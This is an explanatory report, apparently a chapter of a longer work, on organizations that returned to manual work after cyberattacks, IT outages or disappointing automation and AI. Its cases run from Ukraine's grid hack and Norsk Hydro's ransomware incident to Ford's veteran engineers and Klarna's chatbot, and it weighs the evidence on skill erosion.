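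The United States mostly chose paper ballots counted by machine. American ballots often cover many contests, which makes a full hand count slow. After Florida's disputed presidential count in 2000, Congress paid for new voting equipment, and many counties bought paperless touch-screen machines. Computer scientists warned that nobody could check these machines, and by 2009 more than half the states had passed laws requiring a paper trail, according to Jacobs and Pieters.

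Virginia had to return to paper quickly. In July 2017 hackers at a Las Vegas conference broke into several kinds of voting machine, including some that Virginia used. The state's technology agency then tested the machines and found serious weaknesses. On 8 September the State Board of Elections withdrew approval of all paperless machines still in use, 60 days before an election for governor and two weeks before early voting began. State law already required their removal by 2020, so the board brought the deadline forward by almost three years. The order affected 22 cities and counties, which had to buy or borrow scanners, and the election took place on schedule. Most of Virginia already used paper ballots and scanners, so the 22 could follow a procedure their neighbours knew well.

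In one race for Virginia's legislature that November, a recount ended in a tie after three judges examined a disputed ballot. A paperless machine would have left no ballot for them to examine, but it also wouldn't have accepted such an ambiguous vote.

By the 2024 presidential election, nearly all American votes had a paper record, and Louisiana was the main exception. But a paper record protects an election only if someone compares it with the machine's total. In a risk-limiting audit, officials count a random sample of ballots by hand and keep enlarging it until it strongly supports the reported winner, or until they have counted every ballot. Closer races require larger samples.

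The Dutch government has looked again at machine counting, this time using scanners on ordinary paper ballots. In *MKBA Elektronisch stemmen tellen*, a cost-benefit study for the interior ministry, Van Doorn, Dümmer and colleagues (2025) estimated that scanners in every polling station would cost €201.7 million over eight years and save €16.9 million. The benefits slightly exceeded the costs only for scanners at central counting sites in large towns. After the current hand count was explained to a panel of citizens, 76% had some or a lot of trust in it, compared with 53% for a machine count. Van Doorn and colleagues concluded that a sample audit would reduce the loss of public control but not remove it, and advised against electronic counting for now.

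The ministry hopes to introduce the smaller ballot, which would fit in a scanner, for the 2029 European election. It will reconsider electronic counting when it decides on the ballot. If towns buy scanners, they will still have paper ballots to count by hand when a scanner fails. But they may not have enough people to count them, because the whole €16.9 million saving would come from using fewer volunteers.

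## Attacks and outages that forced a return to manual work

Virginia's election officials had 60 days to replace their paperless voting machines, but dispatchers at three Ukrainian power companies had no warning on 23 December 2015, when hackers took over their screens and began switching off the electricity. Sudden losses like this are the closest thing to an experiment on whether organizations can still work manually. Companies that choose to return to manual work have usually checked that they can, while attacks and faulty software updates also affect companies that never checked. The evidence is still limited, because attackers choose their victims and there is rarely a comparison group.

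### How the attackers cut the power

Each of the three companies distributes electricity within one region. The power passes through substations, where transformers lower the voltage and large switches called circuit breakers can disconnect a line. Dispatchers in a control room watch the network and operate the breakers using software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

The attackers had been inside the companies' office networks for more than six months. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study for the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, reconstructs how they got in. Employees opened emailed Word and Excel files, which installed a program called BlackEnergy 3. The attackers stole passwords and used them to cross from the office network into the control network, which seems to have required only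 a username and password. The three companies used different control software, so the attackers had to learn three systems.

On the afternoon of the 23rd, the attackers took over the dispatchers' workstations and used the companies' software to open the breakers. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes workers watching the cursors move and finding that the attackers had changed their passwords. The three attacks began within 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power.

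The attackers then tried to prevent the companies from restoring power. They loaded faulty software onto the converters that pass commands from the control network to the equipment in each substation. This permanently disabled the converters, so a dispatcher who got back into the control system still couldn't close a breaker remotely. A program called KillDisk erased files on workstations and servers and left some of them unable to start. At one company the attackers had also scheduled the backup power supply to shut off, which blacked out a control centre at about 6 p.m. Thousands of fake calls jammed at least one company's phone lines, so customers couldn't report outages.

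CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government's account, relies on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organizations, and its investigators couldn't examine the technical evidence themselves. The number of affected substations is uncertain. E-ISAC gives at least 27 for all three companies and thinks the true figure is higher, which it must be, since the same document lists 30 at one of them, Kyivoblenergo. Lee and Conway's *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* puts the total at more than 50.

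### Closing the breakers by hand

With no remote control left, the companies sent out crews in trucks. The crews found the breakers that the attackers had opened, switched the substation controls from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers on site. According to SANS Institute's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, everyone had power again within three to six hours. Kyivoblenergo lost 30 substations from about 3:35 p.m., which cut power to 80,000 customers, and it restored power to the last of them at 6:56 p.m.

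This was possible partly because a local grid doesn't need a computer to keep electricity flowing. If the SCADA system fails and nothing else changes, the breakers stay where they are and the lights stay on. The SANS Institute analyst had seen many SCADA failures that caused no outage. The crews therefore had a short job at each substation, whereas a Metro driver has to control the train for the whole trip. The attackers may also have helped by accident, because destroying the converters presumably left them unable to reopen the breakers that the crews had closed.

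Running the grid afterwards was harder. Two months later, all three companies were still working under what CISA called "constrained operations". They had no remote control of some substations and couldn't trust their own networks. Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode, and Lee and Conway say those companies went without automation for almost a year.

That year would be the best available evidence of the burden of long manual operation, but it is poorly documented. None of these accounts gives the number of people the companies posted to substations, what they paid in overtime, or how much longer it took to fix ordinary faults. Dispatchers presumably had to send someone to a substation for switching they had once done with a mouse click.

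The blackout itself did little harm. December was unusually mild, with temperatures in the fifties Fahrenheit across much of the country, and hospitals and important government buildings had their own generators. Customers in the affected regions were used to power cuts. E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, although the companies would probably have disagreed.

### Old equipment and practised crews

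American officials and journalists soon attributed the quick recovery to manual controls and the workers who went out to the substations. E&E News reported in July 2016 that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. Suzanne Spaulding, then an undersecretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited "the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go".

The claim about equipment is partly right. After the attackers wrecked the converters, somebody had to close each breaker at the substation, which required controls there. But the controls didn't have to be old. A new substation would have done just as well if it had a local switch that worked independently of the network.

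E-ISAC argues that the Ukrainian companies were attractive targets because their networks were so automated that someone could open breakers at many substations remotely. A company with no remote control would not have had this blackout. The Ukrainian companies had kept their manual controls when they added automation, and having both helped them.

The evidence about the crews is mostly testimony. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, write that the operators "still knew how to run things manually" because they already dealt with lightning strikes and broken equipment. That is plausible, and Bainbridge thought operators of reliable systems would lack this kind of practice. But nobody measured the crews' skill, and all three companies recovered, so there is no company with unpractised crews to compare them with. The public record also depends on a small group. Lee and Conway wrote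 the E-ISAC analysis with Michael Assante, and Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems.

It also helped that the crews had a few dozen substations to visit in three regions and that the attackers hadn't physically broken the breakers. Lee and Conway warn against treating the six-hour restoration as a defensive success, since the operators had no way to notice or stop the takeover.

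### Whether American utilities could do the same

In January 2016 the SANS Institute warned that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. In the American debate, some people doubted that manual restoration was possible at all on a large modern grid, while others were confident that it was.

Tom Fanning, the chief executive of Southern Company, a large American utility, thought the industry could run manually. "We used to do it," he told a conference, according to E&E News. The industry did once run that way, but that is little evidence of what its current staff can do. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's team for industrial control security, was more cautious. He thought manual control was easier to maintain with staff in one small region than spread over several states.

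Simple arithmetic supports Edwards. If a crew needs an hour to reach a substation and close its breakers, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours but need 30 hours for 300. A bigger utility has more crews, so restoration time depends on the number of substations per crew and the distance crews must travel. Automation tends to increase both, because a company that can operate its substations remotely doesn't need to keep people near them.

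American utilities have field crews, who restore power after every large storm. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, most customers in the New Orleans area had electricity again within 14 days, according to *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (Humphreys, 2024), a report for the US Congress. Storm crews know the substations and are used to emergencies, but they usually work with a control room that can monitor the network. The Ukrainian crews had lost that monitoring.

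Humphreys also reports that the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid had no record of a control-system failure that cut off American customers. Less serious failures happen fairly regularly, so American operators get some practice at working without their computers. But the breakers are in the right positions during those failures, so operators haven't had to work out which of several hundred an attacker has opened.

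Communications may be a bigger weakness than skill. In a large US Department of Energy exercise in 2021, many organizations had no second or third way to communicate when the normal one was degraded. Crews who close breakers without talking to each other or to a dispatcher can overload a line or endanger a colleague. Phil Tonkin, who managed protection and control systems at the utility National Grid in 2015, recalls in Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that engineers used to plan separately for a failed relay, lost communications or an operator's mistake. After the Ukraine attack, they also had to plan for all three at once.

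Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence would be "a step backward", and that companies should write more secure software and patch it better. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents large utilities, replied in effect that no defence works every time. Aaronson has the better argument, because the Ukrainian companies had firewalls, antivirus software and a patching programme and still lost control. But Thomas has a point about budgets, since a utility that pays for extra crews has less to spend on security.

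Assante and two colleagues, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, proposed a compromise that would put people and non-programmable controls only at the most important parts of the grid. One of them remembered a man called Fred who slept at a substation and changed settings when someone phoned him. A utility would need very few such workers if it chose the substations well.

The claim that American utilities couldn't do what the Ukrainians did is therefore too strong. They have crews, and many have probably kept some local controls. A large utility would quite likely take much longer, but no attack has tested this.

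### Faster attacks and broken transformers

The same group of Russian military hackers struck Ukraine's grid again in December 2016, this time with software that sent the commands itself. Lee and Conway estimate that the software could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes the year before. Attackers could therefore open breakers at many more substations at once, but crews would still need as long as before to drive to each one.

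The 2016 attack caused no major outage, partly because the hackers made programming errors. Ukrainian operators again went out and closed breakers by hand, but they couldn't see the state of the whole system, which put the equipment at risk. The attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when a fault sends too much current through it. If that had worked, a crew that closed a breaker onto a faulty line could have wrecked a transformer, so an attacker who expects a manual recovery can try to make it dangerous by disabling the relays first.

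A third attempt, in April 2022, reached nine substations before Ukrainian defenders stopped it. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said the Russians had been "constantly training us, drilling us" since 2014. Humphreys lists the operators' use of manual controls as one of five reasons the cyberattacks did so little damage. The others are familiarity with Russian methods, the attackers' mistakes, luck, and foreign help. He doesn't say how much each contributed.

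Missiles and drones did far more harm, damaging or destroying 41 of the 94 most important high-voltage substations in government-held territory by spring 2023. The average household was without electricity for a total of five weeks between 10 October and the end of December 2022. Skilled crews can't improvise a large transformer the way they can close a breaker, so during those months Ukraine depended more on its stocks of spare equipment and on parts from abroad.

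### Norsk Hydro's uneven recovery

In March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, locking files so that the attackers could demand payment to unlock them. The company's businesses lost their computers at the same time but coped very differently.

The smelters, which make the metal, kept running almost as usual. Two days after the attack became public, they were running partly by hand to keep the infection from reaching them, according to Insurance Journal (2019). A week later, Hydro described production of primary metal and rolled sheet as normal, "with higher degree of manual operation". Hydro's own history of the attack, *2019*, adds that the workarounds were labour-intensive and that staff worked around the clock, but it doesn't give the number of people needed.

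Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders, was hit much harder. The company published its output as it recovered.

| Date in 2019 | Extruded Solutions, main units | Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 50% (whole division) | Not given separately |
| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
| 27 March | Not given | 20% |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
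| 12 April | 85–90% (whole division) | Not given separately |

The difference probably arose because extrusion workers need more information from computers. A smelter makes a few products continuously, and its workers can see much of what they need to know. An extrusion plant makes many different parts to order, so its workers need to know who wants which shape, in what length and by when. If the orders are on a locked computer, even skilled workers with a working press don't know what to make. The pharmacists in Barcelona had the same trouble with electronic prescriptions. However, Hydro didn't publish an analysis of why the units differed, and it shut some plants at first as a precaution.

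Technicians were restoring computers throughout, so the later percentages include both manual production and returning automation. The last figure measures "average value creation", which isn't quite the same as volume. The figure for 21 March is probably the closest to what the division could manage without its systems, though it includes plants that hadn't restarted.

AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity* reports Hydro's preliminary estimate that the first full week after the attack cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, or about $40 million. Extruded Solutions bore most of the losses. More than three weeks after the attack, Hydro had not returned to normal IT operations, and the extrusion plants were using "a lot of workarounds".

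### A pipeline that stayed shut

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. When ransomware locked some of its office computers on 7 May 2021, the company shut down the whole 5,500-mile pipeline because it feared the infection would spread to its operational technology, the computers and controllers that run pumps and valves. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on 12 May.

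In the meantime, Colonial ran some smaller lines by hand, along with one larger line between North Carolina and Maryland while stored fuel lasted. This was a small part of its normal business. Thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

Colonial had a good way to stop the pipeline but a poor fallback. A year later the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million. It alleged that Colonial had failed to plan properly for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had made the national disruption worse. It is hard to know how much fuel a better-prepared company could have moved during the five-day shutdown.

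Colonial also had a harder job than the Ukrainian crews. A closed breaker stays closed, but operators of a long pipeline have to keep adjusting its pumps and valves to hold the pressure within safe limits, and a mistake can burst the pipe. Keeping the pipeline shut for five days was expensive but may have been sensible if the company didn't know how far the attackers had got.

### Hospitals on paper

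Hospitals can't stop work when ransomware cuts off access to their electronic records. Doctors write orders by hand, nurses keep charts on paper, and someone carries test results from the laboratory to the ward. Staff may not be able to look up a patient's allergies or earlier scans.

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) compared American hospitals hit by ransomware between 2016 and 2021 with other hospitals over the same period. They used insurance claims from Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people over 65. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 25% in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks. The attacked hospitals therefore kept at least three-quarters of their normal volume, much more than Hydro's extrusion plants did at first.

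But the quality of care seems to have suffered. Among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, the share who died there rose by roughly a third, from about three in 100 to about four in 100. Looking only at these patients makes the comparison fairer, because hospitals under attack turn ambulances away, and the people who arrive afterwards may be more or less sick than usual. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the estimate is based on fairly few attacks and deaths. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from unfamiliar paper procedures and how much from the loss of scanners, monitors and old records.

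Some of the harm falls on other hospitals. In May 2021 ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego for about four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two nearby emergency departments that the attack didn't hit. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, visits rose 15%, from 6,114 to 7,039, and ambulance arrivals rose 35%. The number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled, from 158 to 360, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. The study only compared periods before and after the attack in one city, so other changes that spring might have contributed, but it is hard to explain a sudden doubling of strokes except by diverted patients.

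The attacked hospitals could treat fewer people because neighbouring hospitals, whose computers still worked, could take the others. This is harder when many hospitals lose their systems on the same day. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to check 2,232 American hospitals and found disrupted services at 759, about a third. Most of the services came back within hours. The scans could not show whether staff coped on paper or whether any patient was harmed.

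### How much work people kept going

The cases measure output in different ways, so the table is only a rough comparison.

| Case | Output by manual work | How long | Staff | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Power restored to all of about 225,000 customers | 3–6 hours to restore; months to almost a year without full automation | Crews sent to substations; number unknown | Blackout of up to six hours; wrecked control equipment |
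| Hydro, smelting and rolling, 2019 | Close to normal | At least three weeks | More labour than usual; number unknown | Small production losses |
| Hydro, Extruded Solutions, 2019 | About 50% at first, 85–90% after three weeks as computers returned | More than three weeks | Work around the clock; number unknown | Most of a loss of about $40 million in the first full week |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A small part of normal deliveries | Five days | Unknown | Fuel shortages; ransom of about $4.4 million |
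| US hospitals with ransomware, 2016–2021 | 75–83% of Medicare patients in the first week | About three weeks | Not measured | About one more death per 100 patients already admitted |
| US hospitals in the CrowdStrike failure, 2024 | Not measured | Mostly hours | Not measured | Not measured |

Organizations kept the most output where the physical process could continue with little information, as in the smelters, or where people had a single simple action to perform, as at the Ukrainian substations. They kept less where each job depended on data held in a computer. The hospitals are a partial exception, since they kept most of their patients, but their care seems to have become less safe. An organization that measures only its output during an outage could easily miss such a decline in safety.

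The staff column has the least information, although it matters a great deal. Hydro's employees could work around the clock for a few weeks because they knew the emergency would end, but nobody could staff a factory that way for five years. A company would have to record the extra hours to find out what a permanent return to manual work would cost, and no company here published them.

Most of these outages lasted hours, days or a few weeks, and the people working through them had often done the job by hand before or still did parts of it every week. The Ukrainian companies went without full automation for much longer, but their crews had never stopped visiting substations. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether an organization could return to manual work if it automated 20 years ago and has since replaced everyone who remembers the old method. Hospitals may be the first to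 find out, because many of their younger doctors and nurses have never worked on paper except during an outage.

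## Companies that took work back from software and AI

Most of the people who worked through those cyberattacks and outages knew how to do the job by hand. At the Finnish IT services firm that withdrew its fixed-asset accounting program in 2015, some accountants had forgotten how, and one had never learned. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues came across this in 2016 while interviewing staff about automation in general. They went back several times, and their later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, the last in 2020. Journalists have since reported on several companies that took work back from AI, but in much less detail.

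### What the accountants had forgotten

In Finland, the amount a company writes off for a machine each year can differ between its accounts and its tax return. If a company writes off €10,000 in its accounts and €15,000 for tax, someone has to record the €5,000 difference and carry it forward. Otherwise the books stop matching, and after a few years the error is hard to trace.

The program did these calculations, filled in the tax forms and drafted answers to likely questions from the tax office. One accountant recalled pasting these answers into replies without thinking much about them. The program also had a help function that explained its steps, but the accountants rarely used it because the results were always right.

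Before the switch to the new system, the accountants asked for the features they would need, but they couldn't list them all because they didn't know everything the old program did. The people planning the new system left out the function that recorded the difference between the accounts and the tax figures, because they took it for a "luxury feature". Nobody noticed for months, and the firm ended up missing two years of entries. The tax office and clients began to ask why balance sheets didn't match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

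Bainbridge worried about an operator who takes over from a machine and does the job clumsily, but these accountants left out part of the job because they didn't know it existed. A company that only tests whether staff can do the steps on its own list could easily miss this kind of loss.

### Two years of relearning

The firm had made some effort to keep the skill by appointing one accountant to attend outside training on fixed assets and teach the others. It encouraged the others to attend outside courses but did not require it, and it never assessed what they knew. One of them recalled not paying attention during the internal sessions because the program would handle any change in the rules. The appointed expert disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining knowledge.

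The remaining accountants could still open past client records in the old program, so they copied its tax form into a spreadsheet and tried to reproduce the numbers. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. For the hardest cases, the firm hired consultants from the company that had sold it the program. The firm also sent its accountants on courses at the chamber of commerce, made attendance compulsory this time, and had them write manuals.

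By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Neither paper quantifies the cost. One accountant who had handled fixed assets as a sideline now spent most of her time on them, and the team leader remembered the period as "excruciating".

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* explains the loss with a model of four feedback loops. In two, people make a tedious task easier, either by getting good at it, which takes time, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately. The other two are vicious circles that erode skill. In one, workers who rely on the software check less and forget more, which makes the task harder to do by hand and gives them more reason to rely on the software. In the other, managers see output improve and find no business case for enforcing training, so skills decline further.

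The model is plausible, but the researchers built it from the same case it explains. Only four of the people they interviewed had lost skills themselves, and all were recalling past events. Professional accountants who reviewed the model found it useful, but their review didn't test whether it predicts skill loss elsewhere. The two papers also give different figures for how long the firm used the program, more than a decade in the first and seven years in the second.

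The program's results were fine, but the firm's managers had withdrawn it because they wanted one uniform accounting system. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still thought such software highly beneficial and blamed complacency for the trouble. The manager was also glad that the team understood the work again. But accounting firms have thin profit margins, and the firm later tried to automate the more repetitive steps in the new system.

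### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 Ford executives told reporters that the company had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to fix its quality problems. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been relying more and more on automated quality systems and had not got the results it wanted. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product by giving its design requirements to AI.

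Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, puts the cost of Ford's recalls at $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In 2025 Ford set a record for the most recalls by any carmaker in one year. But it is unclear how much AI was to blame for these quality problems. The executives' reported remarks include no example of a defect that the AI tools missed. Ford (2026), in its own account of its recovery, blames pandemic disruption and the growing complexity of software in cars, and doesn't mention any failure of AI.

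Many of the engineers were former employees, but others came from suppliers, so headlines describing them as rehired were only partly true. Some had presumably never left, since GoAuto, an Australian motoring publication, reports that Ford had "brought back, hired or promoted" them. Ford's own account also gives a lower number, roughly 300.

Ford cut several hundred engineers and other salaried staff in 2023. Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023) attributes the cuts to costs and the move to electric vehicles. There is no public evidence that the same people came back, so it would be wrong to conclude that Ford had fired these engineers and replaced them with AI.

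The veterans have no daily production duties. They hold compulsory weekly reviews to look for weak points in a design before it reaches a factory. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools that had disappointed. Ford has returned some of the judgement about designs to people, but it still automates much of its inspection. In 33 plants, it uses AI and more than 1,000 cameras to inspect parts such as hose and electrical connections. The system alerts a worker to fix any fault it finds.

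Ford's quality seems to have improved. JD Power (2026), which surveys new-car buyers, ranked Ford first among mass-market brands, up from tenth a year earlier. Ford buyers reported 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the veterans. Over the same few years Ford replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. Its largest improvement was in infotainment, which Ford attributes to better software. The survey covers only the first three months of ownership. Ford remained the most recalled carmaker in America, although recalls often involve cars designed years earlier and would be slow to reflect better engineering.

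### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs. It said that its new voice bot, which sorts incoming calls, had reduced the number of calls. But the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, reported in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

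The bank dropped the cuts in August. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the workers, who could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. The union says management admitted it had not considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

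The union has an interest in the dispute, but the bank's admission supports the union's main point. The bank never published the call figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the bot failed to reduce calls or reduced them by less than demand grew. In the second case, the bank would have made a forecasting error, and the bot might still have worked as designed.

This was an easy reversal. According to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, the jobs had been under review for three weeks, so the people who did them were still there and in practice. These workers made up less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff. The bank did not suggest in its statement that it would give up the bot.

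The bank also kept cutting jobs. Finance Sector Union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit* describes a later round of about 300 cuts, mostly in technology. Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, reports about 120 more. The bank was integrating AI throughout its business at the time, but Henderson links only six of those positions directly to automation.

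### Klarna's freelancers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. It stopped hiring, and its workforce shrank by more than a thousand. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said Klarna had given too much weight to cost and the result was "lower quality". He said Klarna would now make sure customers could always reach a person.

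Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that Klarna started with only two freelance agents, who could work from home and choose their hours. Siemiatkowski thought some future agents might be Klarna's own customers. A spokesperson said that Klarna would still not replace employees who left, and called the company "very much still AI-first".

Klarna had also kept human agents, employed through outside contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot in 2024, found that it recited the company's help pages and quickly passed him to a person. He called it a filter in front of customer support. Klarna therefore had a working fallback throughout, and in 2025 it changed how it staffed that fallback and how readily customers could use it.

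The chatbot's role then grew. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that it did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive, a customer service trade publication, contrasts this saving with the cost of customer service and operations, which rose by 19% in a year, from $42 million to $50 million a quarter. But Klarna's active users increased by 32% over that year, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. This is consistent with savings from the chatbot but doesn't prove them.

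The evidence on quality conflicts. Siemiatkowski blamed the focus on cost for poor quality, but Klarna claims in its financial reports that customer satisfaction never dropped and that the chatbot scores as well as people do. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers to complicated questions. Both could be true if most questions are simple, because average satisfaction could then stay high even if customers with difficult problems got bad service. Leggett also pointed out that Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to present its savings favourably.

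### IBM and McDonald's

The evidence that IBM reversed its automation is weak, though articles about AI reversals often include the company. Information Age mentions in half a sentence that IBM rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources division with AI. It gives no numbers and doesn't say whether the new staff did the work that AI had taken over. If IBM automated personnel tasks and then hired programmers or salespeople, for example, it moved its spending to other jobs without reversing the automation.

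McDonald's ended a three-year trial of an AI system that took drive-through orders. Ivanova reports that the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Restaurants presumably found it easy to go back to having staff take these orders, since staff take orders at the counter every day.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys suggest that such reversals are common, but they measure several different things. According to Ivanova, an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives found that only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. That figure doesn't measure reversals, because a company can keep using a system that saves less than it hoped. IBM also sells AI systems and advice on using them, so it may gain from persuading executives that they need help.

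According to Forrester, which sells research and advice on technology, 55% of employers regret AI layoffs. An employer can regret a layoff without undoing it, or may regret only how it chose the people to dismiss.

A survey by Sinch, which sells messaging and calling services to businesses, found that three in four large firms had rolled back an AI agent. Sinch may benefit if firms decide their agents need better supporting technology. In software, rolling back often means restoring an earlier version, so unless the question ruled that out, a firm that replaced a faulty agent with last month's version could have answered yes even though no person took over any work.

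The closest figure to a count of reversals comes from a survey in which 32% of US hiring managers had rehired for a role cut because of AI. This is the share of managers who rehired, not the share of jobs that came back. If 100 managers each cut 20 jobs and 32 of them later refilled one each, the survey figure would be 32%, but only 32 of the 2,000 jobs, or 1.6%, would have come back. The figure's meaning also depends on whether it covers all hiring managers or only those who had cut jobs.

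Surveys about jobs cut because of AI depend on someone's opinion of why a job disappeared. The Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of using AI as a cover for ordinary cost-cutting, and a manager who did that might give the same excuse in a survey. Workers are often even less likely to know the reason, which is a problem for employee polls such as the October 2026 poll of 2,036 workers by SHL, a company that sells staff assessments.

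### Oversold or adjusting

One reading of these cases is that the companies bought AI that couldn't do the job. Ford's executives and Commonwealth Bank each admitted a mistake. In IBM's survey, 64% of chief executives said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits. Companies that buy out of that fear will probably make some bad purchases.

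The other reading is that companies are learning which tasks to automate while automation grows overall. What happened to the automated systems mostly fits this reading.

| Company | Who did the work afterwards | What happened to the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish accounting firm | The same accountants, with consultants from the program's vendor | Program withdrawn; some automation later added to the new system |
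| Ford | About 300 to 350 experienced engineers, many of them former employees | AI tools reprogrammed; AI inspection in 33 plants |
| Commonwealth Bank | The same staff, unless they chose to leave or move | Voice bot apparently kept |
| Klarna | Outsourced agents and new freelancers | Chatbot's claimed workload rose from 700 to 853 agents |
| McDonald's | Restaurant staff, presumably | Drive-through system withdrawn |

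Both readings could be true, since Klarna may have oversold its chatbot in 2024 and still have been right that it could handle most questions. The evidence that AI fell short also goes out of date quickly, because the chatbot Orosz tested in 2024 was much weaker than those available two years later. A company that brings people back because its AI performs poorly has less reason to keep them once the AI improves.

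Overall, the second reading fits these companies better. Only McDonald's gave up its AI system altogether, and the accounting firm withdrew a program that worked. However, these large companies chose what to announce and when. Ford, for example, talked about its veterans in the week it won the quality ranking. A company that quietly dropped an AI tool and went back to its old methods would be a clearer example of overselling, but it would have little reason to publicise it.

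### Hiring the skill back

Commonwealth Bank's reversal clearly worked because the displaced workers had not yet left. Ford's worked partly because displaced workers could still be hired. There is no evidence that Klarna's former agents returned, and Klarna didn't need them, because other people could learn to answer its customers' questions. Leggett complained that Klarna had lost agents who knew the company, which suggests that the new ones may have been worse at first.

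All these companies needed someone with the right skills, but not necessarily someone they had dismissed. When a company cuts a job, the person who did it may keep practising the skill at a competitor, supplier or consultancy. The skill then remains available on the labour market, and other employers pay to maintain it. Ford could recruit from suppliers because they had kept experienced engineers in work. The Finnish firm could hire consultants because the vendor's other customers still paid it to understand fixed assets.

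A company can therefore lose its manual capability and still recover it, as long as other organizations keep theirs. A company that expects to be able to hire an expert when needed has little reason to pay for years of practice it may never use. But if its competitors and suppliers reason the same way and all automate the same task, none of them will have experts for the others to hire.

The vendor may be the last to keep the skill, because its staff have to understand the task to program it. The Finnish accountants were fortunate that their vendor was willing to help even though they had just dropped its product. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* warns that a vendor gains bargaining power over a customer whose staff have lost their skills. If the vendor is also the customer's only source of experts, the customer needs the vendor both to run the automated system and to stop using it.

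Hiring is also slow. Ford took three years to assemble its 350 engineers, about ten a month, though it may not have been trying to go faster. That pace is acceptable for improving the design of future cars, but the Ukrainian power companies needed crews the same afternoon. Hiring would also be harder if a whole industry reversed automation at once, because the companies would all be bidding for the same people.

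The supply of people who can do the work by hand also shrinks as they age. An engineer who was 45 when a task was automated will be 65 twenty years later and may have retired. Those still working will be years out of practice, unless some employer still does the work by hand. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank turned back to people within about a year of introducing their AI systems, when plenty of experienced agents were still available, so their success is little evidence that a company could do the same in 2046.

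Some skills will remain available in the labour market longer than others. Many industries need people who can talk to customers, so a bank can probably still hire call-centre workers even if other banks have automated. Few employers need someone who knows how a particular truck's wiring tends to fail. Companies with such specialised work have more reason to keep their own experts, but doing so will also be more expensive because the experts will have less ordinary work to do.

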